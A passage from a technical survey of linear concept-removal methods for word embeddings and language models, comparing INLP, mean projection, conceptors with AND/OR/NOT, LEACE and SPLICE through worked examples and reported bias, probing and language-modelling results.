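| Association of gender with career and family | 0.738 | 0.008 | 0.173 |
| Association of gender with maths and art | 0.584 | 0.084 | 0.191 |
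| Association of gender with science and art | 0.467 | −0.310 | 0.110 |

The last three rows come from the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which measures whether, for instance, career words are closer to men's names and family words to women's. A score of zero means no association. INLP did better on SimLex-999 and on two of the three association tests. On the third, it produced an association in the opposite direction.

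INLP's improvement seems to come mainly from having fewer dimensions, and very little of it from removing gender. To test whether its extra rounds remove subtle traces of gender that mean projection misses, Haghighatkhah and colleagues followed one mean projection with 34 projections along random directions, chosen to favour those in which the data vary most. Over 500 runs, the average SimLex-999 score was 0.478, close to INLP's 0.489. Random projections alone gave 0.447. Most of INLP's gain also came between rounds 8 and 14, when a linear classifier could already barely detect gender.

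The association scores are harder to explain. After a mean projection, random projections gave about the same average score as INLP on the career test, a slightly worse score on maths and a better one on science. Without the mean projection, random projections mostly made the scores worse. Removing gender first is therefore necessary, but the later INLP rounds have no clear advantage over random projections. The test is fragile because each set contains only about eight words.

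The rise in the SimLex-999 score may not be reliable either. When Iskander and colleagues ran INLP on GloVe, the score fell from 0.400 to 0.389. They used a different correlation coefficient and started from a different score, so the two experiments aren't directly comparable.

On the biographies, Haghighatkhah and colleagues compared 28 mean projections, one per profession, with 300 rounds of INLP for BERT. Mean projection gave an accuracy of 75.2% and reduced the gender gap from 0.153 to 0.087, while INLP gave 74.7% and reduced the gap further, to 0.065. With FastText vectors, mean projection was better on both measures. The case for mean projection is therefore stronger when an experimenter wants to change one thing and leave the rest of the space alone than when the only goal is a fairer classifier.

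Because mean projection is sensitive to outliers, Haghighatkhah and colleagues also propose using the Tukey median, a central point that has a substantial share of the class on both sides of every plane through it. They prove that after removing the line between the two classes' medians, any linear classifier must make nearly as many errors as a single projection can guarantee. They didn't test this method because finding the median in hundreds of dimensions takes too much computation.

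### What projection does to a dataset

Johansson (2024), in *What Happens to a Dataset Transformed by a Projection-based Concept Removal Method?*, shows that publishing a collection of representations after removing gender from it may reveal the gender labels, even if the original data contained no information about them.

He proves this for mean projection, using a classifier that assigns each held-out point to the class with the nearer mean, where the class means are computed from the other points. After mean projection, this classifier gets every held-out point wrong, except that a point lying exactly at its class mean produces a tie.

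For example, suppose both class means are 0 after the projection and class A consists of the points −3, 1 and 2. If we hold out 2, the mean of the other two is −1. The mean of class B is still 0, which is closer to 2, so the classifier wrongly assigns it to B. In general, holding out a point moves its own class's mean away from it and leaves the other class's mean unchanged. Uninformative data would give about 50% accuracy with balanced classes. An accuracy of 0% is as informative as 100%, because reversing every prediction recovers the labels.

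The effect is easiest to see when there are more dimensions than examples. For example, any two of four perpendicular unit vectors are 1.41 apart. If two of the four are labelled A and two B at random, projecting out the difference between the class means leaves vectors with the same label 1.41 apart but brings those with different labels to a distance of 1. The distances now depend on the labels, even though the labels were assigned at random.

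Johansson found the same pattern with INLP on random data and on product reviews labelled positive or negative. Cross-validated accuracy fell far below chance within a few rounds. It dropped to zero almost immediately with word-count representations but took more rounds to fall with BERT representations, especially in larger datasets. A point's nearest neighbour also tended to have the opposite label.

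He then tried to recover the labels without using them. He used anti-clustering, which forms groups whose members are as different from each other as possible, whereas ordinary clustering groups similar points. When the dimensions far outnumbered the examples, the groups often matched the original labels perfectly, even when the labels had been assigned at random to random data.

This is a serious problem for privacy, or for a statistical analysis that assumes the data points are independent, but it matters little if the edited representations are only used to train a classifier, which was the original purpose of INLP. It arises because we fit the projection on the same data that we edit and then analyse. Johansson notes that it goes away if we can set aside separate data for fitting the projection.

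### Several protected attributes at once

A classifier can treat women and men equally, and black and white people equally, and still treat black women worse than everyone else. Subramanian, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Debiasing Techniques for Intersectional Biases*, extended INLP to handle such combinations. They train a separate probe for each group and stack the weight matrices. A vector is in the null space of the stack exactly when every probe sends it to zero, so this null space is the intersection of the probes' null spaces. The probes don't need to be perpendicular and can be trained in parallel.

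The difficulty is the number of groups. One of the datasets contained tweets labelled as hate speech or not, along with the tweet author's gender, age, location and race, each with two values. For each attribute, a group can specify one of the two values or leave it open, which gives 3⁴ = 81 groups, or 80 without the group that includes everybody. Stacking 80 probes removed 80 dimensions per round, and the classifier's performance collapsed after four rounds.

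Subramanian and colleagues slow this down by removing only the leading principal component of the stacked weights, which is the direction the probes have most in common. Each round then removes one dimension instead of 80, which gave a much better balance between performance and fairness.

The equal-means theorem suggests that 80 dimensions per round is more than linear guardedness requires. Four attributes with two values each divide people into 16 non-overlapping combinations. If all 16 have the same mean representation, so do all 80 groups, because each group is a union of these combinations. The differences between the 16 means span at most 15 dimensions. Removing those dimensions once would guard all 80 groups on the data used to estimate the means, though Subramanian and colleagues didn't try this.

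They measured unfairness by how far each group's true positive rate, the share of its positive cases that the classifier finds, was from the overall rate. The original hate-speech classifier had an F-score of 0.806, an average deviation of 0.102 and a largest deviation of 0.338. For each method, they picked the fairest version that lost no more than a set share of its performance on development data. With a 10% limit, INLP with all 80 groups had a test F-score of 0.737, an average deviation of 0.054 and a largest deviation of 0.199. INLP with only the separate attributes had an F-score of 0.732 and deviations of 0.076 and 0.242, so including the combinations helped.

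With a 5% allowance, however, the 80-group version had a largest deviation of 0.453, which is worse than the original classifier's, so an edit that is fairer on average can still harm the worst-treated group.

A model trained from the start with explicit limits on these deviations did better overall. The difference was clearest in a second dataset, where the task was to tell nurses from surgeons, and 87% of the nurses were women and 90% of the surgeons were men. INLP barely reduced the average deviation, from 0.100 to about 0.09, whereas the best constrained model reached 0.041 with almost the same F-score as the original. INLP chooses directions without taking the main task into account, so it works poorly when gender and profession are this closely linked. But it doesn't require retraining the whole model.

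### What later comparisons found

Researchers have also used INLP to study what language models rely on. In amnesic probing, they remove a property such as part of speech from a model's representations and see whether the model gets worse at predicting words. This test is only valid if the edit removes that property and little else.

In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) tested this on BERT. They compared INLP with mean projection and with LEACE, Belrose and colleagues' method, which a later section explains. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions, which should do less harm than removing a property the model depends on. The original model predicted 94.1% of words correctly, which is high because the words weren't masked.

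| | Grammatical role (41 labels) | Fine part of speech (45) | Coarse part of speech (12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directions removed by INLP | 779 | 765 | 240 |
| Word accuracy after INLP | 8.7% | 14.6% | 73.0% |
| After as many random directions | 4.7% | 4.9% | 90.2% |
| Directions removed by mean projection | 41 | 45 | 12 |
| Word accuracy after mean projection | 79.5% | 65.4% | 86.9% |
| After as many random directions | 94.0% | 93.9% | 94.1% |

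INLP failed the control for two of the three properties, because removing random directions did more damage than INLP did. Mean projection and LEACE passed for all three. An experimenter using INLP couldn't have concluded that BERT uses grammatical roles.

The control was unfair to INLP, though. BERT's representations have only 768 dimensions, so removing 779 random directions would normally leave nothing. INLP's 779 directions overlapped, and removing them reduced the rank of the test data from 739 to 110. A fairer control would have removed 629 random dimensions, as many as INLP did. Even so, an edit that removes 85% of the dimensions can't isolate one grammatical property.

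In another check, Dobrzeniecka and colleagues removed the grammatical roles and then gave the model the correct ones. Word accuracy recovered to 96.8% with mean projection but only 87.1% with INLP, which again suggests that INLP had removed something else the model needed. Even so, they found 125 papers since 2024 that cite INLP without mentioning either alternative.

INLP sometimes needs only a few rounds. In *Reason to Rote* (2025), a study of how language models memorise answers, three rounds or fewer brought a probe's accuracy below 10%. One target was the entity that links the two steps of a reasoning problem. When there are many possible entities, though, a single round can remove many dimensions.

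In other cases, a probe can still detect the concept after many rounds. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tried to remove information about whether a statement is correct from five language models. It measured the remaining information by AUC, the probability that a probe scores a random correct statement above a random incorrect one, so 0.5 is chance. After 32 rounds of INLP, the AUC was still between 0.58 and 0.75. RLACE, which searches for the projection that most hinders the best linear probe, reduced it to between 0.48 and 0.51 in all five models.

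Overfitting may be part of the reason. For GPT-2, the smallest of the five, the probe's AUC on its training data was 1.00 before any removal, but the AUC reported before RLACE was 0.77. A probe that fits its training data this much better than other data has partly learned noise, so INLP uses a round to remove a direction that is partly noise.

*When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026) shows that INLP can remove far more dimensions than necessary. Averaged over three language models and seven target concepts, new linear probes had a balanced accuracy of 89.3% before any edit. Removing 20 dimensions with INLP reduced it to 66.9%, while removing one with LEACE reduced it to 66.3%. Removing 20 random dimensions left it at 89.1%. Neither method got close to 50% on held-out questions, so both had trouble estimating the right subspace from limited data.

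INLP does better against LEACE when the test is nonlinear. In *MANCE*, Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026), the last two of whom helped invent INLP, compared erasers on 13 language models and three concepts: gender, safety and sycophancy, which is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. After each edit, they trained a small neural network to recover the concept. They allowed edits to lower accuracy on a related property that should survive, such as profession, by at most one point. On average, the network's accuracy differed from that of a constant guess by 15.2 percentage points after INLP and 19.1 after LEACE.

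INLP may do better here because it removes more dimensions, and with them some of the nonlinear information. The comparison also favours INLP, since Avitan and colleagues report the best of its many rounds for each case, while LEACE produces only one result. In a timing test on gender, INLP took 287 seconds and LEACE took 3.7.

The paper's own method, MANCE, repeatedly trains a nonlinear probe and moves each representation in the direction that most weakens the probe's prediction. It restricts these moves to directions in which nearby, unedited representations vary. Applying MANCE after INLP reduced the remaining 15.2 points to 1.8. The nonlinear information that INLP leaves behind can therefore be removed with little further damage to the protected property, but not with a single linear projection.

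## Conceptors: a graded form of intersection and removal

An orthogonal projector keeps or deletes each direction completely, so we have to decide where a concept's subspace ends. A conceptor avoids this decision because it scales each direction by a factor between 0 and 1. Jaeger (2014) introduced conceptors in *Controlling Recurrent Neural Networks by Conceptors* to retrieve one of several patterns stored in a single recurrent network, which feeds its state back into itself. When a repeating sequence of five numbers drove a network of 100 neurons, the network's states stayed in a five-dimensional subspace, and a projector could single out that pattern. When a sine wave drove the network, its states spanned all 100 dimensions, although most of the variation was in a few. The projector onto their span was therefore the identity, which filters nothing.

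### Fitting a conceptor

Let R be the second-moment matrix of a collection of representations, which is the average of xxᵀ over the collection. If we subtract the mean from every x first, R is the covariance matrix. The conceptor is the matrix C that minimises

average of |x − Cx|² + λ‖C‖²,

where ‖C‖² is the sum of the squared entries of C. The first term is small when C leaves the representations unchanged, and the second is small when C is close to zero. Setting the derivative to zero gives C(R + λI) = R, so

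C = R(R + λI)⁻¹.

C has the same eigenvectors as R, and a direction with eigenvalue σ in R gets the gain σ/(σ + λ). With λ = 1, eigenvalues of 9, 1 and 1/9 become gains of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. As λ shrinks towards zero, C approaches the projector onto the range of R.

This λ is a regularisation constant, not the attenuation strength in x − λPx. They have opposite effects, since a larger regularisation constant lowers every gain and so removes less. Many papers specify the aperture α instead, with λ = α⁻². The softened projector that Moreira and colleagues used to train nested subspaces is also a conceptor, with R = XXᵀ.

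The right λ depends on the scale of the representations. *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* fitted conceptors to seven behaviours, such as sycophancy, in three language models. At λ = 400, the largest gain was 0.17 in one Qwen model but 0.002 in Llama 3.1 8B. Lowering λ raised the largest gain across all 21 conceptors to 0.77 at λ = 25 and 0.997 at λ = 0.25.

### NOT, AND and OR

Let C and B be conceptors with second-moment matrices R₁ and R₂ and the same λ. Jaeger defines NOT C as I − C, which turns a gain of 0.9 into 0.1. For invertible conceptors,

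C AND B = (C⁻¹ + B⁻¹ − I)⁻¹.

By De Morgan's rule, C OR B is NOT (NOT C AND NOT B). This equals the conceptor for R₁ + R₂, so OR pools the two collections.

C AND B is the conceptor for the parallel sum of R₁ and R₂, which is (R₁⁻¹ + R₂⁻¹)⁻¹. This follows because C⁻¹ = I + λR₁⁻¹ and B⁻¹ = I + λR₂⁻¹, so C AND B = (C⁻¹ + B⁻¹ − I)⁻¹ = (I + λ(R₁⁻¹ + R₂⁻¹))⁻¹.

On an eigenvector that C and B share, we can treat a gain c as a resistance of c/(1 − c) ohms. AND connects the two resistors in parallel, and OR connects them in series. Two gains of 0.9 are two resistances of 9 ohms, which make 4.5 ohms in parallel, and 4.5/5.5 is a gain of 0.82. The last column of the table applies the Anderson-Duffin formula directly to C and B:

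| Gains in C and B | C AND B | C OR B | 2C(C + B)†B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The two methods agree when every gain is 0 or 1. A gain of 1 corresponds to an infinite resistance, and two infinite resistances in parallel are still infinite, so AND doesn't need the factor 2. Jaeger proves that the AND of two orthogonal projectors is the projector onto the intersection of their subspaces, even if they share no other eigenvectors.

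With softer gains, C AND C is the conceptor with λ doubled rather than C itself, which is why two gains of 0.9 combine to give 0.82. Combining ten copies would reduce the gain to 0.47. To find the common part of two estimates of one concept, we should therefore halve λ in both before applying AND, which restores the original gains if the estimates are identical. The order and grouping of several ANDs don't matter, but the distributive law fails, so we can't rearrange expressions that mix AND and OR as we would in ordinary logic.

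The three edits from the beginning now have graded versions:

| Edit with subspaces | Edit with conceptors |
|---|---|
| Keep M⊥ ∩ N⊥ | NOT (C OR B) |
| Remove M ∩ N | NOT (C AND B) |
| Remove M ∩ N⊥, protecting N | NOT (C AND NOT B) |

### Directions that nearly coincide

Conceptors can treat nearby directions as partly shared, but only if their small gains aren't too small. Suppose C passes one direction in a plane with gain 1 and the perpendicular direction with gain δ, and B does the same for a direction at angle θ to the first. The largest gain of C AND B is on the bisector, where it is

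1/(cosθ + (1 − cosθ)/δ).

| Angle | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.01 | δ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10° | 0.88 | 0.40 | 0.06 |
| 45° | 0.28 | 0.03 | 0.003 |
| 90° | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 |

As δ goes to zero, the gain goes to zero for every positive angle, as it does for exact projectors.

This matters when there are fewer examples than dimensions. With 200 sentences in a 4,096-dimensional model, a conceptor has a nonzero gain in at most 200 dimensions, so it has no inverse. Jaeger's general definition of AND uses pseudoinverses and the projector onto the intersection of the ranges of C and B. Two 200-dimensional ranges in 4,096 dimensions generally share only the origin, so C AND B is zero however close their directions are. Using a numerical cutoff to decide which gains count as zero brings back the tolerance problem that conceptors seemed to avoid.

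C AND NOT B is safer because every gain of a fitted conceptor is below 1, so NOT B has no zero gains and its range is the whole space. The intersection of the ranges is then the range of C.

### Why NOT doesn't erase

Applying NOT C replaces x with x − Cx, which shrinks each direction by a different amount. Every gain of C is below 1, so I − C is invertible, and a new linear probe can compensate for this shrinkage with larger weights.

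*When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* tested this on the same target concepts as INLP and LEACE, which had reduced balanced accuracy from 89.3% to about 66%. After the conceptor edit, new probes still reached 89.3%. The test used λ = 400, where the gains were so small that the edit barely changed the representations. Invertibility guarantees that the information survives at any positive λ, but it might be hard to recover a direction whose gain was 0.997 with a probe trained on limited data.

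Even when the information survives, an edit can change what the model writes. One edit in the same study multiplies a representation's deviation from the target behaviour's mean by 2(I − C). At λ = 400, this lengthens the deviation in every direction, because the doubling outweighs the conceptor's attenuation. The control doubled the deviation without using C. Including C changed the text in 285 of 480 matched pairs of responses. But across 12 combinations of model and behaviour, it changed the average strength of the behaviour by only −4.75 to 5.25 points on a 100-point scale, and every confidence interval included zero. With only the unedited model for comparison, an effect of the doubling could have been mistaken for an effect of the conceptor.

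### Reducing bias in BERT and GPT

Yifei, Ungar and Sedoc (2022), in *Conceptor-Aided Debiasing of Large Language Models*, used all three Boolean operations to reduce social bias. Conceptors had worked on static word vectors in earlier studies but had given inconsistent results on BERT, which Yifei et al. attribute to poorly chosen words.

They recorded the model's representation of each gendered word in sentences from a collection of English texts. They fitted a conceptor C to these representations with λ = 1, then multiplied the model's sentence representations by NOT C, which is I − C. This method uses the word representations themselves, whereas Bolukbasi and colleagues used differences between paired words such as "she" and "he". C therefore also captures what the gendered words share with each other and with ordinary words, so NOT C weakens more than gender.

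They used OR to pool three word lists: common words such as "daughter", rarer ones such as "cowgirls", and first names. The OR of three separate conceptors reduced bias more reliably than one conceptor for the combined list. This may be because each second-moment matrix is an average, so the group with the most occurrences dominates a combined list, whereas OR gives each list equal weight.

The main bias measure was the Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT), which applies the earlier word association test to sentences. The table gives the average absolute score over six gender tests and the average score on GLUE, a set of nine language-understanding tasks:

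| Model | SEAT before | SEAT after | GLUE before | GLUE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.620 | 0.311 | 77.7 | 79.5 |
| BERT Large | 0.332 | 0.207 | 78.8 | 78.9 |
| GPT-2 | 0.285 | 0.095 | 73.0 | 72.9 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.812 | 0.639 | 75.8 | 75.9 |
| GPT-J | 0.940 | 0.833 | 78.2 | 78.1 |

For BERT and GPT-2, Yifei and colleagues chose the text collection and word filter that gave the best bias scores, which partly explains why those models improved most. INLP reduced BERT's SEAT score further, to 0.204, but also reduced its GLUE score to 76.8. The stable GLUE scores show that the conceptor edit did little harm to language ability, but not that it removed only bias, because a separate classifier is trained for each GLUE task and can compensate for an invertible edit.

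The edit gave a less favourable result on WinoBias, which tests whether BERT can identify the occupation a pronoun refers to in sentences that either match or contradict gender stereotypes. It reduced the F1 gap between male and female pronouns from 38.3 to 22.3 points, but increased the gap between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences from 11.2 to 27.0. For female pronouns, F1 rose from 31.8 to 52.8 in stereotypical sentences but only from 17.0 to 20.1 in anti-stereotypical ones. The edited model evidently relied more on stereotypes, though Yifei and colleagues consider the trade-off acceptable.

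They also inserted a conceptor after every layer of BERT and continued training the model. This reduced the two gaps to 17.0 and 4.1 points and the SEAT score to 0.280. But the GLUE score fell to 76.7, and the scores for male pronouns fell from 66.4 and 58.9 to 41.0 and 39.3, so the gaps narrowed partly because the model did worse on male pronouns.

AND served to reduce intersectional bias, such as associations with black women in particular. They combined a gender conceptor with a race conceptor and then applied NOT to the result. The scores are again average absolute SEAT scores:

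| Edit to BERT | Gender tests | Race tests | Combined tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.620 | 0.620 | 0.673 |
| NOT gender | 0.311 | not given | 0.613 |
| NOT race | not given | 0.577 | 0.635 |
| NOT (gender AND race) | 0.591 | 0.604 | 0.434 |

The AND edit seems well targeted, since it barely affects the separate gender and race scores, but its effect on the combined score is hard to interpret. If C is the gender conceptor and B the race conceptor, B⁻¹ − I is positive semidefinite, so x·(C AND B)x is never larger than x·Cx. By this measure, the AND edit removes no more than the gender edit in any direction, yet it lowers the combined score by four times as much. SEAT depends on the cosines between representations, which can rise or fall when an edit removes more, so a lower score doesn't necessarily mean that less information about gender and race remains. The paper also lists identical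 results for the gender edit and the race edit on all five combined tests, so one set is probably a copying error.

### How much concepts overlap

An edit to one concept can damage another if their subspaces overlap. In *The Geometry Of Conceptors In Neural-Activation Spaces*, Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026) measured this overlap in five language models for sentiment, political leaning and expressions of depression. For each concept, they wrote 100 pairs of opposing sentences, such as "I feel great today" and "I feel bad today", and fitted one conceptor to all 200 sentences. They then compared the 20 directions with the largest gains.

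If P and Q project onto two such 20-dimensional subspaces, the overlap is the trace of PQ divided by 20. This is the average squared cosine of the principal angles, and it equals the inclusion score that Moreira and colleagues used. Averaged over layers, the overlaps were:

| Model | Sentiment and depression | Sentiment and politics | Depression and politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.321 | 0.154 | 0.163 |
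| Gemma 2 9B | 0.300 | 0.134 | 0.143 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.332 | 0.169 | 0.182 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.318 | 0.096 | 0.108 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.221 | 0.035 | 0.042 |

Sentiment and depression had the largest overlap at every one of the 168 layers measured across the five models.

Hard removal deletes all 20 directions of a concept, and the overlap is the average fraction of squared length that another concept's directions lose as a result. If u is a unit vector in the sentiment subspace and P projects onto the depression subspace, removing the depression subspace leaves u with squared length 1 − |Pu|². Averaging over 20 perpendicular sentiment directions gives one minus the overlap. In Llama, removing the depression subspace therefore deletes 31.8% of the squared length of the sentiment directions on average, while removing the politics subspace deletes 9.6%.

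All 20 directions count equally in these percentages. Real representations vary more along some directions than others, so the representation of an actual sentence could lose a larger or smaller share.

Random 20-dimensional subspaces of Llama's 4,096-dimensional space would overlap by 20/4,096, or 0.005, on average, so even 0.1 is far above this baseline. But if the representations varied mostly within 200 dimensions, unrelated subspaces would overlap by about 0.1. The overlap with politics may therefore reflect little more than the general structure of the model's representations.

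Some of the shared structure may come from topic and wording. To test this, Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues fitted sets of 20 directions to sentences expressing sentiment and to neutral sentences about the same topics. In Llama, the sentiment set captured 32.0% of the squared difference between positive and negative sentences on a new topic, while two neutral sets captured 14.8% and 15.9%. Expressing sentiment therefore adds structure, but directions from neutral sentences already capture about half as much of the difference.

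### Why an overlap isn't an intersection

An overlap of 0.318 doesn't tell us whether the two subspaces share any directions exactly. The squared cosines of the 20 principal angles add up to 20 × 0.318 = 6.36, and very different sets of angles give this total. Six pairs of directions could coincide, with one more pair at 53 degrees and the rest perpendicular. Or all 20 pairs could be about 56 degrees apart:

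| Consequence | Six shared directions, one pair at 53° | Twenty pairs at 56° |
|---|---|---|
| Dimension of M ∩ N | 6 | 0 |
| Effect of removing M ∩ N | Deletes six directions | None |
| Average squared length lost when removing all of N | 31.8% | 31.8% |
| Sentiment dimensions left after removing all of N | 14 | 20 |

Here M is the sentiment subspace and N is the depression subspace. In the first case, hard removal destroys six dimensions of M and leaves 13 untouched. In the second, it shortens every vector in M to about 83% of its length but destroys no dimensions, so an unrestricted linear probe could recover everything M contained.

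A list of all 20 angles at each layer would distinguish these cases, but a single overlap can't. The 0.318 is also an average over 32 layers, so one layer might have shared directions while another has none. Given the earlier dimension count, estimated subspaces are unlikely to share a direction exactly, but several angles could still be small enough to indicate shared directions that only look different because of estimation error.

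The leading 20 directions don't contain the whole concept either. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues fitted these directions to product, film and restaurant reviews, leaving out one kind of review at a time. In the reviews left out, the directions captured 84.6% of the squared difference between the mean positive and mean negative representation in Llama, but only 42.7% in OLMo. For political stance, where they left out one topic at a time, the figures were 57.7% and 30.3%. Hard removal would therefore leave a difference between the class means on new text, which a new probe could use, and it could also damage other concepts.

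### What Boolean combinations do to a model

The geometry study does not directly test the semantic effects of AND, OR and NOT, leaving that to other experiments. A few such experiments exist, but they mostly use conceptors to strengthen concepts rather than remove them.

In *Steering Large Language Models using Conceptors*, Postmus and Abreu (2024) multiplied GPT-J's representations by a conceptor to make the model perform a task. For three tasks that each combined two simpler ones, such as giving a word's antonym in French, they combined the simpler tasks' conceptors with AND. This worked better than averaging the simpler tasks' steering vectors, which are fixed vectors added to the representations.

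*Conceptors for Semantic Steering* (Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tested AND and AND NOT on Gemma 2 2B, with 300 multiple-choice questions for each of two pairs of concepts. Each question had one answer that expressed both concepts, one for each concept alone, and one neutral answer. For one pair, steering with "abortion AND NOT LGBTQ rights" raised the average probability of the abortion-only answer from 0.20 to 0.27 and lowered that of the LGBTQ-only answer from 0.31 to 0.22. This is the clearest sign so far that a Boolean combination can separate two related concepts, although the paper reports only the best settings for each method.

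The evidence for AND is weaker. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues argue that AND needs concepts with substantial overlap. For abortion and LGBTQ rights, whose overlap was about 0.50, AND raised the probability that the answer expressed both from 0.29 to 0.34. But the probability rose at least as much for politics and sentiment, from 0.26 to 0.32, although their overlap was only about 0.19.

The small number of examples also makes these AND results hard to interpret. Each conceptor came from 200 sentences in a 2,304-dimensional space, so it had no inverse and the formula for invertible conceptors didn't apply. Under Jaeger's general definition, AND would almost certainly have been zero for both pairs. The results must therefore depend on how the software handled gains close to zero, a problem that AND NOT doesn't have.

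## Erasing a concept while keeping what a task needs

A conceptor leaves a concept readable, and INLP can delete hundreds of dimensions without making the class means equal. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) makes the class means exactly equal on the data used to fit it, while changing the representations as little as possible. But this change can still hurt performance on a particular task, such as predicting someone's profession after removing gender. A later method, SPLICE, therefore also requires the task's signal to stay the same.

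### The smallest edit that guards a concept

A concept is linearly guarded exactly when every coordinate of the edited representation has zero covariance with every class label. For each class, the covariances between the label and the coordinates of x form a vector that points from the overall mean towards the class mean. Let M be the span of these vectors.

An edit that multiplies x by a matrix E also multiplies these covariance vectors by E, so it guards the concept exactly when E sends every vector in M to zero. Many matrices do this, including the mean projection of Haghighatkhah and colleagues. Those that delete nothing beyond M all keep the same information but represent it with different vectors. LEACE uses the one that minimises the average of |Ex − x|².

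Suppose the representations have mean zero and two uncorrelated coordinates with variances 9 and 1, and M is the line through (1, 1). LEACE edits x = (6, 1) in three steps:

1. Whiten the space by dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation. This turns x into (2, 1) and the direction (1, 1) into (⅓, 1).
2. Remove the component along (⅓, 1) by orthogonal projection, which leaves (1.5, −0.5).
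3. Undo the whitening by multiplying the first coordinate by 3. The result is (4.5, −0.5).

In general, the whitening matrix W is the inverse square root of the covariance matrix Σ, or its pseudoinverse if the representations don't vary in some directions. If μ is the mean representation and P is the orthogonal projector onto the whitened M, the edit is

x′ = x − W†PW(x − μ).

Subtracting μ first keeps the overall mean where it was.

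An ordinary orthogonal projection would send (6, 1) to (2.5, −2.5), which is further from (6, 1) than LEACE's result. This is the nearest point on the line through (1, −1), but a point on another line can be nearer. Guardedness fixes only the direction that E deletes, so we can choose the line on which the results land. LEACE uses the line through (9, −1), where the average squared change is 1.8, compared with 5 for the line through (1, −1).

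Least squares explains this choice. Moving along (1, 1) doesn't change x₁ − x₂, so the edit keeps only this difference. The best linear guesses from it are 0.9(x₁ − x₂) for x₁ and −0.1(x₁ − x₂) for x₂, which are the coordinates LEACE produces. Because LEACE minimises the error in each coordinate separately, the same edit is also best when some coordinates matter more than others. *LEACE* proves this for every distance defined by an inner product.

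In this example, E has rows (0.9, −0.9) and (−0.1, 0.1). EE = E, but E isn't symmetric, so it is an oblique projector.

With two classes, LEACE uses both directions that Fel and colleagues distinguished. It measures the concept with the best linear probe and subtracts along the difference of means. In the earlier example with correlated noise, the probe weights were in the ratio 2 to −1 and the means differed only in the first coordinate, so LEACE turns (x₁, x₂) into (x₂/2, x₂). The average squared change is 1.75, compared with 2 for mean projection and 3 for two rounds of INLP, which delete everything.

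### Angles depend on the inner product

Whitening is equivalent to replacing the usual inner product x·y with x·Σ⁻¹y. Under this inner product, LEACE is an orthogonal projection because (1, 1) and (9, −1) are perpendicular, although the angle between them is 51 degrees in the model's original coordinates.

Whether two orthogonal projectors commute also depends on the inner product. The earlier vectors (3, 1) and (3, −1) become perpendicular only after whitening, so the orthogonal projectors onto their lines commute only then.

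The intersection of two subspaces doesn't depend on the inner product. If W is invertible, a vector v lies in both M and N exactly when Wv lies in both whitened subspaces. Near-intersections do depend on the inner product, so a tolerance of 10 degrees can select different directions before and after whitening. For a concept and a task with two classes each, the cosine of the whitened angle is the correlation between the best linear predictions of the two labels.

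*MidSteer* (Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) uses this framework to analyse steering, which controls a generative model by editing its representations as it runs. A common way to suppress a behaviour is to project out the difference of means. The paper proves that LEACE reduces to this projection when the representations have mean zero and equal variance in all directions. For other data, the projection still guards the concept but generally changes the representations more than necessary.

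### What LEACE removed from language models

Belrose and colleagues removed gender from BERT's representations of the online biographies described earlier. A profession classifier's accuracy fell from 79.3% to 77.3%, and the gender gap fell from 0.198 to 0.084. When they refitted the classifier on the edited representations, its accuracy rose to 78.1%, but the gap rose to 0.158. This is possible because guardedness makes a linear classifier's average score the same for all women as for all men, whereas the gap is measured between women and men in the same profession.

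They also removed 18 part-of-speech categories from one BERT layer at a time. LEACE reduced the rank of the representations by 17. INLP reduced it by 360 over 20 rounds, yet a classifier could still predict the part of speech better than by always guessing the most common one. LEACE had little effect on word prediction before layer 8 and its largest effect at layer 11, while INLP had its largest effect at layer 6. INLP's effect is hard to attribute to the loss of part-of-speech information because INLP removed so much else.

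Because LEACE removes so little, it can be applied at every layer, which Belrose and colleagues call concept scrubbing. They fit the edits one layer at a time, starting with the first, and fit each on representations that already include the earlier edits. Fitting all the edits on the original model could fail, because each edit changes the representations in later layers.

The table gives the prediction error of four models in bits per byte of text, where lower is better. Spectral attribute removal (SAL) deletes the same kind of directions by orthogonal projection, without whitening. The last column gives the error of a baseline that uses only token frequencies.

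| Model | No edit | Random directions | LEACE | SAL | Frequency baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

Removing part-of-speech information did far more damage than removing random directions, so the models seem to rely on that information. SAL did more damage than LEACE in every model, so using SAL alone would have overestimated this reliance. But Pythia 12B did worse than the frequency baseline even after LEACE. A model that had lost only part-of-speech information should still beat that baseline, so the repeated edits probably disrupted other computations too.

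### Keeping the task's directions fixed

LEACE ignores what the representations are for. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, introduced SPLICE, which later papers call SPLINCE, to protect a chosen task. Let N be the span of the covariance vectors for the task's labels. SPLICE requires that

Em = 0 for every m in M, and En = n for every n in N.

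If a nonzero vector v lies in M ∩ N, no matrix E can meet both requirements, because Ev would have to equal both zero and v. This happens when the task label determines the concept. If every nurse in a dataset is a woman and every surgeon is a man, M and N are the same line. If there are more professions and each contains only one gender, M lies inside N.

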